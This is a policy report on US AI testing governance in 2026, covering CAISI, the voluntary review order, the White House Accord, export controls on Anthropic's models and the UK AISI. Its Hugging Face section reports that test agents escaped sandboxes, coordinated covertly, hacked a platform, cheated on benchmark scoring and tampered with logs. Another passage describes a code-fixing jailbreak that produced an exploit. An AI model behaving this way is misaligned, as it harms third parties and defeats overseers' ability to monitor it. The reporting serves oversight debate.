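DeepSeek's own test results suggested a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%. A developer can't practise on a test it has never seen, and CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it knew the results. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA score. An advisory body can do this kind of work well, and the power to fine DeepSeek wouldn't have improved it.

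Testing is harder before a developer publishes a model's weights. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its launch but before the planned release of its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the testers could run. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

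CAISI and UK AISI also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards disabled. Because those models' weights are private, the two agencies could hardly have arranged this without the developers, so even this report on a Chinese model relied partly on the voluntary cooperation of American companies.

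The results therefore depended on developers' goodwill to different degrees. The DeepSeek tests would have gone ahead without any agreements. CAISI attacked the public version of ChatGPT Agent, although it had learned how the system worked through early access. It couldn't have tested Anthropic's unreleased filters without Anthropic's help. Goodwill matters most for the strongest American models, because their developers keep the weights private. If one of those developers withdrew, CAISI could still buy access to the public version, but it could no longer test models in the months before release or test versions without safeguards.

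### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

CAISI's troubles of 2026 began with the removal of Collin Burns in April. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the Commerce Department said it decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Neither account includes any complaint about his ability.

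His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after about three months, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. Some critics say Burns and Fall were both purged. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men, but wrote in the same letter that Fall had resigned. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk gives a reason for Fall's departure, so it is weaker evidence of political interference than Burns's removal. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

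In June, between these two departures, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order on voluntary federal testing. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its story. CAISI would continue to test models and share its results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

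There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help criminals, and the administration was worried about what people might do with models such as Mythos. But CAISI can withhold the dangerous details and still publish a score. In a letter to the White House later that month, Republican senator Ted Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a large role in testing, and asked that CAISI be able to work alongside it and publish where possible.

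The halt wasn't complete, as NIST published the Kimi K3 report in late July. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published a week earlier, covered another Chinese model and included the unwelcome finding that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of an American model released only in February. Both reports evaluate foreign models, a task the AI Action Plan specifically assigns to CAISI. By November, however, AP was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

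Khanna wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why the department had replaced the directors, deleted the page about the agreements and blocked reports. He also complained, citing reports, that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, which the Action Plan requires it to examine. CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation had included such findings, showing that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models. The June order can't fully explain the change, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, published in May, had already left the subject out.

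When CAISI doesn't publish its findings, companies can also characterize them as they choose. When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models that summer, the company announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported. That may well be accurate, but the public heard CAISI's verdict from the company it had tested, while CAISI was under orders not to publish its own reports.

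### Power over companies and independence from the White House

In November two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told AP she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

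Others told AP that being closer to President Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is a serious one, because the White House was already making the important decisions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the Treasury Secretary taking his worries about Mythos to the president's chief of staff and clashing with Cairncross. CAISI had tested Anthropic's models before the Commerce Department blocked them, but according to Transformer, the test results had little influence on that decision. As a small office inside NIST, CAISI is far removed from those discussions. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and few people seem to think this makes the institute's science worthless.

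But the arrangement that AP describes is informal, and it lets White House staff direct CAISI without giving CAISI any right to be heard. It also came after the order to stop publishing, which makes the critics' fears easier to understand. The argument about money is weaker because Congress sets the budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has already made that case to Congress. Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year. So CAISI had support in both the White House and Congress without having to report to the White House.

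CAISI could neither compel companies nor resist instructions from its own government. People often treat all of this as proof that it needs regulatory powers, but compelled access would have fixed only the first weakness. If CAISI had had the right to test every frontier model in June 2026, it would have had more results that it wasn't allowed to publish, and the White House could have removed Burns just as easily. A legal duty to publish would have helped with the second weakness, but CAISI would still have needed each company's permission to see its unreleased models.

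CAISI's independence will matter more if Congress gives it more power. The James Madison Institute has warned that a regulator would become a political tool. That warning is harder to dismiss now that the administration has just dropped a director, according to the Post, for having worked at one of the companies concerned.

Independence also affects what companies are willing to share. In the simple model of disclosure, the chance of punishment depends on CAISI's own powers and on everyone who can give its staff orders or ask to see their files. A company on bad terms with the White House has reason to be careful with an office that answers to the White House, even if the office can't fine anybody. Anthropic let CAISI test its new safeguards in the summer of 2026, but it was then trying to get its models back on the market, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what it would have volunteered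 without that pressure.

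## The voluntary federal review and the White House Accord of 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order that led to the pause in CAISI's public reports. The order set up a voluntary federal review of new models and gave most of the work to agencies other than CAISI. In late September, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, in which the companies promised to check themselves. Neither document gives the government new power over developers that decline to take part.

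### The order of 2 June

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST). The order does not name CAISI.

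The departments' first task was to create a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials, none of them from NIST. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons.

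The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Trusted partners get a model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos in April, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Under the order, the 30 days come before this limited release, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The water utility in the invented case could be a trusted partner and start looking for weaknesses in its network before any criminal had the model.

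The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could offer a single afternoon and stay within its terms. A developer could also offer nothing without breaking any law.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls. Congress could still pass a licensing law.

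Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. Some administration officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* notes that the May draft already ruled out licensing. The late changes therefore affected how long the government could look at a model, but the review would have been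 voluntary either way.

The cut from 90 days to 30 may matter less than it appears, because Ball and Frazier asked for only two or three weeks in their proposal for CAISI. But a month is short if testers find a flaw that forces a company to restructure its safeguards, as Anthropic once had to.

### The unpublished framework

In Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. The news came out on 3 August. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which the White House still kept private. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

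Most public information about the framework comes from people the White House briefed. They told Axios, for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It leaves out open models such as DeepSeek's. Various officials would review the models, with no single agency in charge. They would keep the models in high-security environments and log who had used them, which should ease companies' fears of leaks. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testers would then see roughly what customers will get, but companies would have less time to fix any problems the testers found.

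There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret, as CAISI does with some of its own tests, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House briefing agreed to the arrangement, but a smaller developer that wasn't invited can't easily volunteer for a review whose terms it hasn't seen.

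Secrecy also weakens the main pressure on companies to take part, which is the fear of headlines about bypassing federal testing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. A journalist would therefore struggle to establish that a company had bypassed testing. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. He called the process "productive", but nobody outside it can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues that the country shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

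### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day senators blocked a bill to require government testing, Trump signed the Accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign.

The Accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

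- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them

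In the water utility case, the first layer would produce the six-in-ten result. The internal team would ask whether anyone had properly tested the filters, the auditor would check the team's answer, and the directors would have to make sure the company dealt with any weakness. This design is sensible and covers training, which the June order's pre-release review does not, but it gives no role to CAISI or any other agency.

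Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the Accord contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". Having companies review one another would at least bring in outsiders with the right expertise, but the four layers don't include this. The companies only agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

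The four layers resemble how American listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. But the law requires these accounting checks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish companies that mislead investors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the Accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

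The day before the signing, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests had found that it didn't meet safety standards. Supporters of self-policing can cite this as evidence that a company can block its own release without being ordered to. But OpenAI was enforcing its own decision, and a competitor with looser standards could have released a similar model. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

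### Who checks that the companies comply

At the signing, Trump suggested a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He therefore knows how a regulator gets companies to take audits seriously, but his task force has no comparable powers over AI developers.

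The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises the task force's charter, which The Wall Street Journal saw. The charter treats industry as the primary manager of risk. It calls for a review of how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". The task force could still recommend new powers, though the charter doesn't suggest that it should. The government can extend the task force's work beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an agency.

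Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, but the companies' own directors and hired auditors are due to do the checking. If a company misses a date, the task force can complain, and the White House can decide whether to tell the public.

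### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The Biden White House had tried something similar in 2023, when it secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether all 16 companies had kept their commitments.

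They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were often vague. For instance, it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

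The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The study included five of the Accord's six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Meta (67%) and Nvidia (50%). Their average was about 71%, well above that of the other companies. The sixth signatory, xAI, hadn't signed the 2023 commitments.

Companies did worst on protecting their weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but this can't be right. There were three indicators and no company met them all, so even if the other five companies had each met two, the average would have been under 21%.)

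The study is better at showing what the public could verify than how companies behaved. A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything, and describing its security in detail could help thieves. High scores may partly reflect things companies would have done anyway. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments, and recommended that companies publish a progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

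Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on the indicator most relevant to CAISI, sharing information with the government, and they did so because of their 2024 testing agreements with CAISI. There was no public evidence of sharing at the other 14 companies, despite their general promise to the White House. Specific agreements with an office that had staff to run the tests produced better results, although they were also voluntary.

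The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by calling for an external auditor, and the companies have since accepted deadlines. But its auditors report to the board, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything. Researchers trying to repeat the study in two years might have even less published material to work with.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed what outsiders can learn when a company lets them investigate. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it. The agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and together they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

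Most of the independent evidence comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

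The public learned this in stages. OpenAI dated the incident to 7–13 July. Cotra recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the three researchers started work a week before OpenAI revealed key details in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference held each August. The researchers published their report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI released its own technical report the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

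OpenAI deserves some credit for letting in researchers who were free to embarrass it and did. But the investigation needed OpenAI's permission and was partly on its terms. OpenAI decided which week counted as the incident, although Wijk and colleagues also looked at events from 26 June onwards. It could also redact the report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. A reader commenting on the forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, still objected to "extremely restrictive terms for access" and wanted the law to force companies to open up after severe incidents.

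A body with the power to demand records could have chosen the dates itself, asked more questions after the sixth day, and looked further into why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for signs of similar earlier incidents. A law that covered only documents would not let investigators rerun the models, and it would not provide researchers who could understand the records. CAISI would also need more staff and the power to compel access to the models.

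The power would have done little to prevent the attack. The June order's review wouldn't have prevented it either, because that review concerns models that a company is about to release, and these agents did their damage during OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's engineers might also have been more guarded with an investigator who had legal powers.

Investigators also need to know about an incident before they can demand records. In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA responded to this kind of incident with the ten practices described earlier. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include preserving models and test environments for investigators, which matters when agents may tamper with logs. The agencies also ask developers to tell CAISI and the NSA about incidents and near misses in which agents escape their controls. Developers must still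 obey existing laws on reporting cyber incidents, but telling CAISI is voluntary. A company may notice and complain if agents break into its systems, but when agents escape a sandbox and stay within their developer's own network, the developer may be the only one who knows.

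## The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

The US government blocked two frontier models in 2026, although Congress had never given anyone the job of approving such models. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners unless it had a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. The controls lasted 18 days.

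### Four days on the market

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to defend their software. Fable 5 went on general release on Tuesday 9 June with strong filters against dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking those filters before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

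Researchers at Amazon then got past the filters. According to Anthropic, they asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and the model pointed out several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

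The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw Fable. Amodei's side argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to act, and the models stayed up until the government issued an order.

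Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The term covered people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had cut off everybody by about 10 p.m.

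The Bloomberg article in Business Standard says that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, citing Reuters, says he warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models. He seems to have named the kind of risk the regulation covers without offering any facts about these models.

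The jailbreak probably doesn't fully explain the export controls, because a ban on foreigners wouldn't stop an American criminal from using the same jailbreak. The ban better fits a worry about Chinese access. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Many people also suspected that the controls were revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this.

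### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Meanwhile the company tried Amazon's technique on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, down to the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit.

That is good evidence that Amazon's finding was minor, but the officials could still reasonably worry about what else might get through the filters. Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without them, and outsiders had got past them within two days. But finding out whether a small flaw in the filters leads to a bigger one requires testing, and the government had allowed only 90 minutes.

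Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed under export controls until 30 June, when he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. It returned to general release the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have the model.

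In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for the testers' research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says that officials had requested the limited launch and objects to this kind of process becoming the default. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

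OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran further tests. The company then got what a source called a green light, and announced on 7 July that the model would go on general release on 9 July. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed the phrase "green light", saying that no such permission "is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

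No legal order is known to have caused the delay, and OpenAI mentions only a request. But the request came while a competitor's main product was off the market. In June another official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 came close to an earlier version of Mythos at writing exploits. Even without a letter from Lutnick, OpenAI's managers could see that their model might also be kept off the market if they refused.

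### How an export licence became a blocking power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology with military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a single company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

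A second rule, the "deemed export" rule, extended the letter's reach inside the United States. Under it, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Together, the two rules barred foreigners from using the models. Because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, the ban in effect applied to everyone. A company that checked its customers' passports could have kept selling to Americans.

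It isn't clear that export law covers remote use of these models. A Fable user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model's weights stay there. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

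The government has two reasonable replies. Foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, so access may give away more than it seems to. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as those containing what someone needs to develop a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, long before a court was likely to rule.

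### What a regulator would have had to do

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria and tests were behind his decision, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. A regulator would normally have had to settle most of these questions before acting.

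Commerce had published no criteria. The closest thing was the official's remark about Mythos's level, which developers could have read only in Axios. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes' notice and only verbal evidence. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had just imposed the requirement. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other departments hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The government also treated the two companies differently, giving Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request.

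Having to write the standard down might also have improved it. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so a published rule requiring them would have banned every frontier model. Someone would have pointed this out during the comment period.

Regulators sometimes have to act before they can explain why, and an AI regulator with emergency powers might also have pulled Fable that Friday. But it would probably have had to produce its evidence soon afterwards.

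### CAISI's part in the decision

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Transformer reports that the centre's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities. The government then made its demand less than a day after Jassy called Bessent, which left CAISI little time to repeat Amazon's test. According to Transformer, the people with influence were those close to the president, such as Bessent, Sacks and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

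Kessler gave Congress a different impression, saying that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Both accounts could be true if officials had CAISI's results but acted on Amazon's report. Kessler didn't claim that CAISI had recommended the controls.

CAISI was more involved in bringing the models back. It tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, praised both. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own experts concluded that even the old filters were very strong.

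### Is this enough power?

The episode can be read as showing that the government already has all the power it needs, so CAISI should stay an adviser. The shutdown took one afternoon, and Anthropic obeyed despite disagreeing. On this reading, CAISI could keep testing models cooperatively while another part of the Commerce Department made the threats. However, no firewall separates the two, and both answer to the same Secretary.

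Export law also leaves large gaps. It gave Lutnick no obvious way to make a company submit a model for testing. It exempts widely published software, so it probably doesn't cover models with downloadable weights once they are online. In the water utility case, it would let him block sales to foreigners but not to the criminal in Ohio.

Another reading is that companies would find a regulator more predictable than these export controls. Anthropic had given government testers access, announced its launch date and heard no objection, but still lost its main product within four days. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex,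 but at least predictable. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

A predictable process can still be slow. The ban lasted only eighteen days, and a regulator following a formal procedure might have taken months to lift it. A regulator would also need a way to judge how bad a jailbreak is, and the industry hasn't agreed on one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the third, since it mostly involved asking the model to fix some code.

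The second reading fits the events better, but it only supports setting rules for the existing power. It doesn't show that CAISI should hold that power. Congress could write criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal into export law and require BIS to consider CAISI's findings before acting.

### Cooperation afterwards

Companies cooperated more after June, at least formally. Anthropic made its new promises, and OpenAI delayed a launch and later submitted its Astra model to the voluntary federal review. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Some of this cooperation would have happened anyway, because Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and the June order had already set up the review.

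This counts against the simplest version of the argument for an advisory CAISI, in which any threat drives companies away. It is much weaker evidence about candour, because outsiders would struggle to notice if a frightened company handed over its model on time but volunteered less about it.

The same applies to people who find flaws in other companies' models. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon's report helped take Anthropic's best products off the market. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched". In future, an investor that finds a jailbreak may prefer to tell only the developer, while a competitor may report it directly to the White House.

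## The UK AI Security Institute: a well-funded adviser

Some people who want a stronger CAISI would settle for an American version of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer it would be good if the United States could do what UK AISI does. Like CAISI, UK AISI can't compel anyone, but it has several times CAISI's money, publishes its findings, and the prime minister listens to it. Its record is therefore a fair guide to how much an adviser can achieve when its government supports it.

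### Mandate, money and staff

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and pays for outside research. Its remit is wider than CAISI's. Besides cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, it studies how models might manipulate people and whether they could evade human control. But developers work with it voluntarily and it has no statutory power, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out.

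The institute's website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although by September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was working from the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, science and trade. The institute's department probably matters less than its connections. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, each used to be the prime minister's AI adviser.

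The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million a year, or roughly $86 million at about $1.30 to the pound. AP puts this at about eight times CAISI's funding and Transformer at almost six times. Both ratios fit the £66 million figure, since only Transformer counts CAISI's technology loan. The gap will probably grow. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 Budget included an additional £120 million for the institute, which would add £30 million a year even if spread over four years.

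The money pays for more than 100 technical staff. The institute can offer more than standard government salaries, though less than AI companies do, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The institute also has priority access to the government's supercomputers.

### Getting access to models

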